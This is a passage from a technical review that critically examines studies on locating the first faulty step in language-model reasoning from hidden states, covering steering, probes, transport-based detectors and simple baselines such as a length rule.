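Sun and colleagues compressed the model's hidden states to 128 dimensions and computed the average state before each step over correct training solutions. While the model solved a new problem, they compared its state at each step with the average for that step. If the distance, or the sum of the earlier distances, passed a threshold, they moved the state towards the average. The table groups the test problems by the number of steps in the original solution. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

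| Steps | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 311 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 333 | 85.9% | 84.7% | 13 | 17 |
| 5 | 235 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 171 | 75.4% | 83.0% | 14 | 1 |
| 7 | 65 | 67.7% | 75.4% | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 31 | 77.4% | 74.2% | 1 | 2 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise the gains of more than 7 points at six and seven steps, where steering corrected 20 answers and made 2 correct ones wrong. Those gains are hard to attribute to chance. Over all 1,245 problems, however, steering corrected 49 answers and made 36 correct ones wrong, a net gain of about one point that chance could easily produce. Sun and colleagues also don't report the effect of steering in a random direction, which matters because any disturbance changes some wrong answers, and some of the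 new ones will be right.

In a separate test, the researchers intervened only where their classifier predicted a failure. It flagged about 162 test problems, of which 90 were wrong. Prompting the model to write another step corrected 26 answers and made 14 correct ones wrong. This was a gain of 0.9 points over leaving the model alone, the best result of the targeted interventions. The paper's larger reported gains, of up to 35 points, are relative to interrupting the model on every problem, which greatly reduced accuracy.

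He and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by pushing its hidden states in the direction that raised PAIR's score. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH-500 and from 74.6% to 76.0% on the logic puzzles. Although the paper describes a GSM8K test set of 500 questions, the published rates fit test sets of 150, 150 and 75. With those sizes, the gains would be 8, 8 and 1 correct answers. On GSM8K, steering would have corrected 12 answers and spoiled 4. If steering were equally likely to correct or spoil each answer it changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

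Steering in the first phase alone raised GSM8K accuracy to 83.3%, and on the other two test sets it did as well as steering throughout. Steering in the fourth or fifth phase changed no GSM8K answers. The scorers thus separated correct from incorrect attempts best where steering had the least effect. He and colleagues explain that an early change can influence more of the remaining solution, while a late state is easier to classify because it is close to the outcome. That explanation seems plausible, and it suggests that the phase with the clearest separation is not necessarily the phase in which a solution fails.

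### What a late separation can mean

The most direct explanation is that the errors happened late. A solution that goes wrong in its last subtraction should look like a correct one until then. This would also fit the late unrecoverable steps that Subhnil and colleagues found, though such a step doesn't have to contain a mistake.

An error may also happen early but become visible only later. A model that misreads a word problem in step 1 may write an ordinary equation and solve it correctly. Its hidden states might look normal until it reaches an impossible result, such as a negative number of apples.

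The late states may instead reflect something other than the error, such as the answer or the model's confidence in it. They can also encode that the solution is about to end, since the model uses the last-layer state to choose between another step and the answer marker. A model with low confidence may continue checking, and its final states will then differ from those of a model about to give its answer, whether or not either has made a mistake.

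Different controls would distinguish these cases:

| Explanation | Control | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The error happened late | Align failed traces at a human-labelled first invalid step instead of at their ends | Separation begins at the labelled step, and most labelled steps are late |
| An early error became visible late | Use the same alignment for traces with early errors | Separation begins well after the labelled step |
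| The states encode the answer | Compare solutions that reach the right answer with and without a labelled error | The two groups look alike |
| The states encode confidence | Match traces by the probability the model gives to its answer | Separation disappears |
| The states encode stopping | Match states by how likely the model is to conclude next | Separation disappears |

Errors can themselves make a model less confident or delay its conclusion, so matching solutions on confidence or stopping could also remove some of the errors' effect. The control for the answer is cleaner, and ProcessBench already contains suitable solutions, with right answers and labelled mistakes. The studies by Sun, Vilas, He and their colleagues and *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics* all label traces by the final answer, which isn't enough to align them at an error.

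Even a separation caused entirely by errors would not date the error in any one trace. Imagine 100 failed traces of five steps each, in which 20 go wrong at each step. Suppose that a trace's hidden state matches those of correct solutions until the error, then jumps 10 units away and stays there. The average distance from correct solutions is:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
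| Traces that have gone wrong so far | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Average distance | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The groups look similar at first and differ most at the end, although the errors are spread evenly across the steps and each trace departs abruptly. Someone who took the peak difference, at step 5, as the location of the error would misplace it in 80 of the 100 traces. With more variation among correct solutions, the difference at step 1 might not be detectable, even though a fifth of the traces had already failed there.

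## Detecting the first invalid step in a single trace

To find the error in a single trace, a method has to score the steps of that trace, and checking the result requires labels that show which step is wrong. Most studies get these labels from human readers or another language model. In one earlier experiment, a program supplied exact labels.

### Problems with a known dependency graph

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote a program that generates school-style word problems. It picks quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and sets which depend on which. It then describes each dependency in an English sentence, shuffles the sentences and adds a question about one quantity. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small. The program also writes a solution that computes only the quantities needed for the answer, each after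 the ones it depends on.

Ye and colleagues trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2, a small, old language model, from scratch on only these problems. It solved 99% of new problems of the same kind. Its solutions follow a fixed format, so a program can check every sentence and identify the first wrong one.

Suppose a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. X and Y are needed, but E is not. Once the solution has computed X, both E and Y are ready to compute, but only Y is needed. Ye and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a quantity is needed, whether it is ready to compute, and whether it is both. Three more probes tested whether one quantity depends on another, whether the solution has already computed a quantity, and what its value is.

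To ask about a quantity, they cut the text at the chosen point, appended a description of the quantity and applied a linear probe to the resulting last-layer hidden state. They also trained a small change to the model's input layer. This extra training could have taught the model part of the task, so they repeated the procedure on a network with random weights, where the probes generally did worse.

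### What the probes show about mistakes

The model rarely failed on problems like those in its training data, so Ye and colleagues looked for mistakes on two other kinds of problem. In the first, they replaced the original question with a new one, which led the model to compute quantities it didn't need, even when its answer was right. The second required more operations than any problem in training and produced real errors. The table shows how often the probes were correct on the shortest problems tested in a medium set and a hard set.

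| Property | Steps examined | All quantities, medium / hard | Examined steps, medium / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | Unneeded steps in correct solutions | 93.4% / 89.6% | 31.6% / 20.5% |
| Ready | First wrong step | 99.3% / 99.1% | 75.8% / 57.1% |
| Ready and needed | First wrong step | 99.2% / 98.7% | 52.2% / 42.9% |

When the model computed an unneeded quantity, the first probe, which read the hidden state at the end of the question, had usually classified that quantity as needed. Ye and colleagues conclude that some mistakes are detectable before the model writes its first step, but the evidence for this comes from correct solutions that included unneeded steps. For first wrong steps, the probes read the hidden state during the solution, at the end of the sentence before the error.

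They also write that errors mainly stem from the model's internal states wrongly marking a quantity as ready, or as ready and needed. The results support a weaker claim, because the combined probe was wrong at about half of the first wrong steps and the readiness probe was right at most of them. Where the readiness probe was right, the hidden state indicated that a quantity was not ready, and the model computed it anyway.

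A monitor without the true dependency graph could flag a step only when the model computes a quantity that the probe marks as not ready. If the probe wrongly marks a quantity as ready and the model then computes it, the monitor would miss the error. Ye and colleagues' results explain many errors of this kind.

Ordinary mathematical text has no dependency graph, and often no complete list of quantities to ask about. A step may split the problem into cases or choose a method, and the steps may be valid in more than one order. The small model was also trained only on these problems, and Ye and colleagues avoid claiming that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4.

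### The first error as an unusual transition

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, tried to find first errors in natural text without a dependency graph. They assume that hidden states move from step to step in a coherent way while reasoning is correct, and that the first error causes a movement unlike the others. They average the last-layer hidden states over each step and reduce the result to 16 numbers, z(t). A transition combines the step's position, its change since the previous step, and the change in that change:

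φ(t) = [z(t), z(t) − z(t−1), z(t) − 2z(t−1) + z(t−2)]

Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that studies the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Here, one distribution is a single point, the transition being tested, and the other is a cloud of N correct transitions, y₁ to y_N. In the simplest version, the transport cost is the average squared distance between them:

S(t) = (‖φ(t) − y₁‖² + … + ‖φ(t) − y_N‖²) / N = ‖φ(t) − μ‖² + V

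Here μ is the mean of the correct transitions, and V is their average squared distance from μ. If the correct transitions were the numbers 1, 2 and 3, then μ would be 2 and V would be about 0.67. The average squared distance from a new transition at 5 to the correct ones would be (16 + 9 + 4) / 3 ≈ 9.67, which equals (5 − μ)² + V.

V is the same for every step, so ranking steps by transport cost means ranking them by distance from the mean. This fits poorly with the idea that correct reasoning follows a manifold. For example, if correct transitions formed a ring, its empty centre would have the lowest transport cost.

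The 16 numbers come from contrastive PCA. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. In hidden states, these may reflect the topic or wording. Contrastive PCA looks for directions in which one group varies more than another. Suppose that first errors and correct steps both have a variance of 10 along a topic direction, but variances of 4 and 1 along another. Ordinary PCA would pick the topic direction. Contrastive PCA would pick the other, because 4 − 1 is larger than 10 − 10. Alvarez and Baheri also take the difference between the group means into account, using the matrix

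M = (m₁ − m₀)(m₁ − m₀)ᵀ + C₁ − αC₀

where m₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of first-error steps, m₀ and C₀ are those of correct steps, and α is set to 1. The 16 leading eigenvectors of M define the projection.

Alvarez and Baheri prove that this projection is the best one for separating the two groups by average transport cost. They also prove that the first step to cross a threshold is probably the first error if the error's transport cost exceeds normal fluctuations by a large enough margin. Neither result shows that real errors have such a margin, and Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that an error without one could escape any detector of this type.

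### What the teacher's labels give away

The method has two parts. A small neural network, the teacher, scores each step from seven features:

- the position z(t)
- its length
- its length relative to the trace's correct steps
- the size of the latest change
- the size of the change in that change
- a running average of the squares of those two sizes
- whether the last two moves point in the same direction

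Before computing these features, the teacher subtracts the mean of the trace's correct steps from every step and divides by their spread. It therefore needs labels showing which steps are correct, even in test traces. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that nobody could deploy it, but treat its accuracy as an upper bound on how much can be learned from the hidden states.

That interpretation is doubtful, because the subtraction can create a signal where none exists. Imagine that every step's vector is pure random noise. A correct step helps determine the mean that the method subtracts from it, so it ends up closer to that mean than a wrong step does. With n correct steps, the average squared distance is proportional to 1 − 1/n for correct steps and 1 + 1/n for wrong ones. For normally distributed noise in 16 dimensions, distance alone would give these results within a trace:

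| Correct steps in the trace | Squared distance, wrong ÷ correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.65 |

When a trace has only one correct step, the subtraction turns that step into exactly zero, and any other step stands out. Errors in ProcessBench often come early, so many of its traces have few correct steps before the error. The teacher's AUROC of 0.91 on ProcessBench is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what its AUROC would be on noise.

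Leakage may not be the whole explanation, since it should help on every dataset. When Alvarez and Baheri trained the teacher on three other datasets and tested it on ProcessBench, its AUROC fell to 0.59. That result is also hard to reconcile with their claim that the teacher transfers stably, although its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.91 when they held out each of the other three datasets instead.

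### How well the student finds first errors

The second part, the student, works without labels at test time. It is a recurrent network that reads a trace's hidden states in both directions, so it can only score a finished trace. Alvarez and Baheri trained it on the step labels and on the teacher's scores. Besides ProcessBench, they used PRM800K, which contains mathematical solutions with step labels, and two collections for factual errors, HaluEval and TruthfulQA. The table gives the percentage of traces for which each method identified the first error correctly:

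| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (uses test labels) | 68.7 | 88.4 | 68.7 | 93.2 |
| Student | 34.4 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 96.8 |
| Linear probe | 24.4 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 89.3 |
| Token entropy | 46.3 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 68.5 |
| Perplexity | 43.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 78.2 |
| Attention scores | 43.8 | 49.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 |

The student outperforms the teacher on three of the four datasets, so the teacher is not an upper bound in practice. On ProcessBench, the student does worse than perplexity, attention scores and token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are for each next token. According to the abstract, however, both the teacher and the student outperform these baselines on familiar data.

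The student did rank ProcessBench steps more accurately than entropy, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.57. But good ranking doesn't guarantee finding the first error, because a single false alarm on an earlier step gives the wrong location. Suppose a detector flags 80% of first errors and 10% of correct steps, independently. With five correct steps before the error, it finds the right step 0.9⁵ × 0.8 ≈ 47% of the time. With twenty, it does so about 10% of the time. A detector that rarely flags steps can also gain accuracy by correctly flagging nothing in traces without errors, which may have helped the baselines.

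The student did not transfer to other language models. Its AUROC was about 0.94 on the model it was trained with, but ranged from 0.33 to 0.59 on the other two. Alvarez and Baheri attribute this to the loss of the teacher's margin. A more basic reason is that each language model has its own coordinates. A number in a Qwen hidden state has no particular relation to the number at the same position in a Llama one, so there was little reason to expect transfer.

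Transfer between datasets is more informative. When trained on the other three datasets, the student identified the first error in 38.7% of ProcessBench traces and 9.7% of PRM800K traces. With PRM800K in the training data, the PRM800K figure was 92.9%. Much of what the student learned on PRM800K must therefore be specific to that dataset. Since the student's input is the whole trace, it may have used cues such as where the text ends.

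### Small probes trained on a judge's labels

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters to predict whether each step is correct, without using the geometric theory. One version takes the hidden states from all layers as input, and another takes attention weights and the scores of the most likely next tokens. The probe processes a step's tokens together before averaging them, so it can take their order into account.

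The training data consisted of about 32,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 10,800 mathematics problems. Ni and colleagues used a language model with access to the right answers to label each step, trying both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B itself. For testing, they used DeepSeek-R1's labels, which agreed with human labels on about 95% of steps from PRM800K and 90% on other material.

They measured performance with PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the method flags. The area summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect method scores 1, while guessing scores the share of wrong steps in the data, so the figures have to be compared with that baseline:

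| Method | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet | Trip planning | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.153 | 0.524 | 0.125 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.257 | 0.116 | 0.173 | 0.565 | 0.265 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.310 | 0.711 | 0.429 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, own labels | 0.558 | 0.673 | 0.264 | 0.799 | 0.553 |

Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. A process reward model is a separate language model trained to judge steps from their text. On mathematics, the best reward models slightly outperformed the probe on average, although the probe is hundreds of times smaller. The probe did better on planning and general knowledge, which neither it nor the mathematical reward models had been trained on. Training the probe on labels from Qwen3-8B worked at least as well on average as using labels from DeepSeek-R1, so the probe's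 success doesn't depend on learning the labeling patterns of the model that supplied the test labels.

Results were less consistent on longer, free-form traces. Qwen3 models in thinking mode don't mark their steps, so Ni and colleagues treated each sentence as a step. For Qwen3-32B, the probe averaged 0.631 on the three mathematics datasets, compared with 0.748 for the best reward model. On GSM8K, the probe scored 0.535, compared with 0.930 for the reward model. On the other datasets, the probe scored slightly higher on average.

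Ni and colleagues also replaced each token's features with an average to see which token affected the score most. The most influential token was the last one in about 40% of steps and a full stop in about 27%. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that information about a statement's truth collects at its end.

These results show that hidden states can help distinguish wrong steps from right ones. However, PR-AUC pools steps from many traces and gives credit for detecting errors after the first. It doesn't measure how often the earliest alarm in a trace falls on the first invalid step.

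### Factual errors in medical reasoning

In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored each reasoning step by how its hidden state moves between layers. Their method, PULSE, averages the hidden states of a step's tokens at each layer, which gives a path through the layers. It measures the length and angle of each move along the path, then divides the lengths by the distance between the path's two ends and the angles by the angle between those ends. For example, if the state moves 3 units and then 4 units at right angles, the ends are 5 units apart and the relative lengths are 0.6 and 0.8. A small neural network then estimates the probability of a factual error from these relative lengths and angles.

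A GPT model that could see the correct answers labelled 4,348 steps from medical exam questions for training. Two graduate students checked every trace with a wrong final answer and a sample of the others. The model had to judge each step independently, and a valid inference from a false premise did not count as an error. ProcessBench defines the first invalid step differently. In the running example, 5 − 8 = −3 is true on its own, so a judge following this rule could accept step 3, where the minus sign was lost.

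Zhao and colleagues compared PULSE with their own adaptation of ReProbe on new medical questions and on biology questions outside the training set:

| Model and test set | PULSE, AUROC | ReProbe, AUROC | PULSE, PR-AUC | ReProbe, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, medicine | 0.739 | 0.735 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, biology | 0.727 | 0.679 | 0.432 | 0.387 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.515 | 0.510 |
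| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.793 | 0.741 | 0.698 | 0.645 |

The two are nearly tied on medicine, and PULSE leads on biology. The biology lead is uncertain for Qwen because, in a later check on 4,097 of the 4,257 biology steps, PULSE had the higher AUROC (0.712 compared with 0.694) but the lower PR-AUC (0.417 compared with 0.438). Removing steps with words such as "might" or "unclear" barely changed PULSE's AUROC, so PULSE isn't merely detecting hedged language.

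At its default threshold, PULSE would be poor at locating the first error. For Qwen on medical questions, it caught 86% of the wrong steps, but only half of the steps it flagged were wrong. Given the number of correct and wrong steps, this implies that it flagged about 48% of the correct ones. If these false alarms were independent, PULSE would have about a 14% chance of getting through three correct steps without flagging any. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

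Zhao and colleagues designed PULSE to decide when a model should look something up. When it flags a step, the system retrieves medical facts and has the model rewrite the step. On 1,511 difficult clinical questions, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 50.3% to 58.8%. But GPT-5.1 was given the questions, the correct answers and the tested model's reasoning when it wrote the collection of facts, although later filtering removed statements that gave answers away. Looking things up at random steps, about as often, raised accuracy to 55.3%, so more than half of the gain required no error detection. When the system used a public collection of medical textbooks instead, accuracy on a sample of 500 of these questions fell from 51.4% to 47.6%. A better-matched public source raised accuracy on another exam from 61.7% to 63.5%, or 11 more correct answers out of 600.

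### Does a detector of failing traces recognise invalid steps?

Probes trained on trace outcomes can find invalid steps only if a score that predicts failure also identifies those steps. *Outcome Is Not Verification* (2026), an anonymous unpublished manuscript, tests this assumption by keeping a step's text fixed while changing the facts of the problem. For example, "u₂ = u₁ + x₂ = 10" is valid if u₁ is 6 and x₂ is 4, but invalid if x₂ is 7. A scorer that relies only on the step's wording can't distinguish the two versions.

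The study uses generated arithmetic and logic problems, so a program can determine exactly which steps are valid. The problems come in pairs, with one fact changed between them. For each problem, the study stores a correct solution and a spliced solution that keeps steps based on the original fact. The final answer is still right if the splice affects only a side branch, but wrong if it affects the main branch.

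Qwen3-4B read the solutions, and the study trained linear probes on its hidden states, averaged over each step and over the last four layers. One probe learned from the final outcome of the trace and another from the validity of each step. The hidden states and training steps were the same for both. The table compares them on the larger test sets:

| Test | Arithmetic, outcome labels | Arithmetic, validity labels | Logic, outcome labels | Logic, validity labels |
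|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid copy of the same text scores higher | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| AUROC for validity among traces with the same outcome | 0.679 | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.975 |
| First invalid step identified | 0.669 | 0.626 | 0.831 | 0.961 |
| First invalid step identified, unfamiliar wording | 0.671 | 0.438 | 0.753 | 0.883 |

The probes differ least on the first test. In some pairs, the invalid copy comes from a trace with a wrong answer, so a probe can choose correctly by detecting the outcome. The second test removes this shortcut by comparing steps only between traces with the same outcome. In logic, training on validity instead of outcome raised the AUROC from 0.697 to 0.975, so the hidden states contained information about validity that the outcome-trained probe made little use of. In arithmetic, the gain was much smaller, and the validity-trained probe reached only 0.730.

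The manuscript describes the arithmetic results for detecting the first invalid step as mixed, since the outcome-trained probe did better. That probe probably did better because it rarely raised an alarm. Two of the three stored solutions for each pair contain no invalid step, and a probe that raises no alarm on them counts as correct. If the test includes all three, a probe that never raises an alarm scores 2/3, or 0.667. The outcome-trained probe scored 0.669 and 0.671, so it may have located almost no errors. A third probe, trained on validity and on ranking the pairs, scored exactly 0.667 on logic with both familiar and unfamiliar wording.

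On this reading, neither arithmetic probe was useful for finding the first error, while the validity-trained probe clearly succeeded in logic. Its drop from 0.626 to 0.438 on unfamiliar arithmetic wording may come partly from the threshold, which the study set on familiar wording. If the new wording shifted all the scores, a probe could still rank steps about as well but flag the wrong step first. The larger experiments used only one random seed, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. Reporting accuracy separately for faulty and correct solutions, as Zheng and colleagues do for ProcessBench, would show whether a probe finds errors or just flags no steps.

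## Do hidden states locate the failing step better than simple rules?

In the arithmetic test of *Outcome Is Not Verification*, a rule that never raised an alarm would have done about as well as the better of the two probes. We therefore need to compare a probe's accuracy with a simple rule's before we can judge it. Subhnil and colleagues built their study around this kind of comparison. They used 35,854 hard mathematics problems, most from DeepMath-103K and the rest from the two hardest levels of MATH. Qwen3 4B and 8B, both in thinking mode, each wrote four solutions to nearly every problem, producing 144,000 traces per model. The 4B model got 20% of its solutions wrong, and the 8B model 17%.

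The probes read hidden states from layers 23 and 24. Subhnil and colleagues chose these layers because probes there best predicted, midway through a trace, whether the final answer would be right, though neighbouring layers did nearly as well. They compared AUROC with that of the strongest method without hidden states, using the 0.05 margin described earlier.

### Detecting that a trace is wrong

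Predicting whether the final answer is right is easier than finding the failing step. Subhnil and colleagues trained a small transformer, the confidence probe, to make this prediction by reading the hidden states of a trace step by step. Its AUROC of 0.81 was only slightly above that of a classifier based on eleven features of the text (0.78 and 0.77). The difference of about 0.035 is too large to be chance but too small to meet the margin.

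The text classifier was a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees. A logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached 0.75 and 0.74 with the same eleven features. If the study had used only this simpler baseline, the probe would have led by about 0.06 and 0.07 and met the margin at both sizes.

Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the probe uses some information that the eleven features do not capture. Part of its success comes from properties of the problem and the answer, since its AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72 after correcting for trace length, difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer is a number.

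### The length rule

To find the failing step, one can also ignore the content of the trace. The length rule predicts that the unrecoverable step of a trace with L steps is

t = round(f · (L − 1))

where f is a fixed fraction. Subhnil and colleagues fit f on problems outside the test set and count a prediction as a hit if it falls within two steps of the labelled step. With f = 0.75, the rule predicts step 15 in a trace of 21 steps, and it scores a hit if the label is anywhere from 13 to 17.

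This crude rule is hard to beat because unrecoverable steps cluster near the end of the trace, with medians 70% (4B) and 75% (8B) of the way through. In a 20-step trace, about half of them would fall in the last six steps (4B) or the last five (8B). A guess counts as a hit if the unrecoverable step falls within a five-step window, so one well-placed guess can cover nearly half of the cases. If unrecoverable steps were spread evenly, the same window would cover only a quarter.

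Some of this clustering may come from the labels, because lucky rollouts late in a trace push the labelled errors towards the end. This favours a rule that always predicts a late step.

### Probes that search for the unrecoverable step

Subhnil and colleagues tested three probes on PIT traces, the only failures that have an unrecoverable step partway through:

- The pointer probe learns from the labelled steps themselves. It reads a finished trace in both directions and gives every step a probability.
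- The value probe learns to predict the rollout success rate at each step. Its prediction is the first step from which all its estimates are at or below 0.1.
- The final-label probe learns only whether the final answer is right, and it picks the step where its estimate drops most.

The table gives the share of traces in which each probe, using only hidden states, placed the error within two steps of the label. The reference traces are a separately labelled set for the 4B model.

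| Model and test set | Probe | Probe's hits | Length rule's hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 2,289 held-out traces | Pointer | 0.463 | 0.469 |
| 4B, 818 reference traces | Pointer, trained without their problems | 0.429 | 0.446 |
| 4B, 205–242 reference traces per run | Value | 0.364 | 0.481 |
| 4B, 205–242 reference traces per run | Final-label | 0.304 | 0.481 |
| 8B, 2,805–2,918 held-out traces per run | Value | 0.429 | 0.503 |

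They trained the pointer probe ten times on the same split, with five random seeds for each of two loss weightings. The weightings set how much a secondary task, predicting the failure type, counted in training. They report that the probe did not beat the length rule in any run. The first row of the table gives the average for one weighting, and the average for the other was 0.452.

The scores are less decisive than "none of ten" suggests. The five runs behind the 0.463 have a standard deviation of 0.013, so they could all score at or below the rule's 0.469 only if four of them nearly matched it. The count probably includes only wins larger than sampling error. The confidence interval for the average difference runs from 2.6 percentage points worse than the rule to 1.4 points better, so the result is a tie.

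The pointer probe reads the whole trace, so it can learn the trace's length and learn to guess late steps. But it did not simply copy the length rule. In each run, exactly one of the probe and the rule was right for 32% to 37% of the traces, and each was the better one about equally often.

The value probe clearly did worse than the length rule. It scored lower in all five runs on the 8B model, which were the only test of localisation at that size. Adding statistics about the model's next-token probabilities lowered the probe's score from 0.429 to 0.405. Its estimates of the success rates had an average error of 0.126 per step, which is worse than the 0.109 from always predicting zero. These errors matter because a small change near the threshold of 0.1 can move the predicted step a long way.

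### Distance from correct solutions to the same problem

The nearest-neighbour method of *REMA* has the weakness of comparing solutions to different questions. Subhnil and colleagues tested a similar idea using traces of the same problem. They measured the distance from the hidden state of each step in a failed trace to the hidden states of correct traces, and checked whether the unrecoverable step was farther away than the other steps. On 76 PIT traces from the 4B model, the AUROC was close to chance (0.5) at every layer tested, from 8 to 36, under four measures of distance.

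The 76-trace test was small, but a larger one gave nearly the same result. At layers 23 and 24, with the best of the four measures, the AUROC was 0.55 on 7,987 traces from the 4B model and 0.56 on 6,881 from the 8B model. Scoring each step only by its position in the trace gave higher AUROCs, 0.69 and 0.74.

If hidden states moved away from the correct ones at the unrecoverable step, three quarters of the way through a trace, and stayed away, their distance from the correct states would rank that step above all earlier steps and level with later ones. This would give an AUROC of about 0.87 within a trace, far above the measured values. However, most problems had only four traces, so a failed trace had at most three correct ones to compare with. If a failed trace used an unusual but valid method, all its steps might be far from those few solutions. The test also pooled steps from the correct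 traces regardless of position, so a misplaced set-up step could look normal.

### What a prefix does not determine

A monitor that runs while the model is writing faces a further difficulty, because whether a step counts as unrecoverable depends on success rates later in the trace. Suppose a model has written ten steps and 5% of continuations from there succeed. In one trace, the model then reconsiders an assumption, which raises its success rate to 40%, and later makes a different mistake. In another, it keeps the assumption until the end. The first trace was still recoverable at step 10 because a later prefix had a success rate above 10%, but the second was not.

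Both traces have the same text up to step 10, so their hidden states up to that point are also the same. A probe that uses only these states must give the same output for both traces, and it will be wrong about one of them. More training or better labels can't change this. The model computes hidden states from the prefix, so they contain only information that the prefix determines, although they may encode it in a form that a small probe can use more easily.

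Subhnil and colleagues prove the general version. A probe can recover the best reachable value V*(t) exactly from a prefix only if

Var(V*(t) | prefix) = 0

which means that every way of continuing the trace gives the same V*(t). An uncertain outcome isn't enough to violate this condition. If the success rate stayed at exactly 5% until the model gave its answer, V*(t) would always be 0.05, even though some answers would be right and others wrong. Where the variance is positive, a probe can still estimate the average V*(t) over possible continuations.

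The study doesn't measure this variance, and Subhnil and colleagues don't use the proof to explain their results. The proof couldn't explain the pointer probe's score anyway, because that probe reads the finished trace.

### Two probes that rank failures in opposite orders

A probe that can't find the failing step might still distinguish between kinds of failure. At a cutoff of 0.5, the confidence probe for the 8B model classified 80% of capability gaps and 81% of PIT traces as correct, but only 47% of near misses. It can miss this many errors despite an AUROC of 0.81 because most traces are correct, so its scores are usually high. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

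One might conclude that PIT traces look more correct to the model than near misses do. Subhnil and colleagues show why this would be premature. They trained a second probe on the same layers, using the final label for correct traces and the rollout success rates for incorrect ones. They then measured how often each probe gave a random PIT trace a higher score than a random near miss:

| Probe | 4B | 8B |
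|---|---|---|
| Trained on final labels | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Trained on final labels and rollout rates | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The first probe usually ranks the PIT trace higher, and the second usually ranks the near miss higher. The second probe's ordering nearly follows from its labels, since a near miss ends with a success rate above 0.1 and a PIT trace ends with a rate of 0.1 or less. But the first probe uses only earlier steps while the second uses both earlier and later ones, and the two also differ in how they weight steps and how long they train. Subhnil and colleagues did not vary the labels alone, so we don't know how much of the reversal the labels cause. Both orderings can be recovered from the hidden states, so neither can count as the model's own assessment of its failures.

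Length and difficulty don't fully explain the first ordering. After controls for both, and for the position of the answer and the best reachable value at prefix 0, the 8B probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a PIT trace than a near miss. For the 4B model, the difference was only 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had set for counting an effect.

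Only one classifier met the AUROC margin, the one that separates capability gaps from PIT traces for the 8B model. It uses transcoders instead of reading hidden states directly. Transcoders are separate networks that approximate a feed-forward block with a very large set of features, few of which are active at once. The classifier's AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best method without internal data and 0.646 for the same classifier on ordinary hidden states. For the 8B model, the transcoder data are 40 times as wide as the hidden states. A random expansion to the same width might have helped too, but Subhnil and colleagues did not test one.

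Token probabilities may help decide what to do after a failure. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities from failed attempts, without hidden states, to sort problems into four groups. Trying again solved 65% of the problems in one group and 40% in another. However, their features were no better than a baseline at predicting which of several interventions would work best on a particular problem.

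### Reasons the hidden states might do better

Subhnil and colleagues don't rule out that the hidden states contain information about the unrecoverable step, and one of their results suggests that they contain some. When the researchers averaged the predictions of the five pointer probes trained with one loss weighting, the ensemble beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points, or about 60 of the 2,289 traces, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 5.0 points. With the other weighting, the gain was 1.7 points and could have been due to chance. The ensembles may therefore have a real but small advantage over the length rule.

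Noisy labels could hide a larger advantage for hidden states. Most prefixes had only 8 rollouts, and even a perfect probe would fail to match the many labels that mark the wrong step. When checked against labels from more rollouts, labels from 8 rollouts per prefix agreed 64% of the time, and labels from 16 agreed 75%. The highest score a probe could reach on these labels is unknown. Subhnil and colleagues consider label noise the more serious of the two limits on their localisation result.

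The other is a fault in how their program extracted the hidden states. To process several traces at once, it padded the shorter ones on the left, but it didn't shift the step positions to match, so it read each step's hidden state up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the traces, the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. Since every step has at least 400 tokens, the error should rarely exceed one step, which is within the tolerance for a hit. But a state from the previous step can't reflect a mistake in the current one. Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

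They selected layers 23 and 24 for predicting the final answer, and other layers might be better for locating the failing step. All the results come from one family of models, tested on hard mathematics problems.

### How the baseline changes the result

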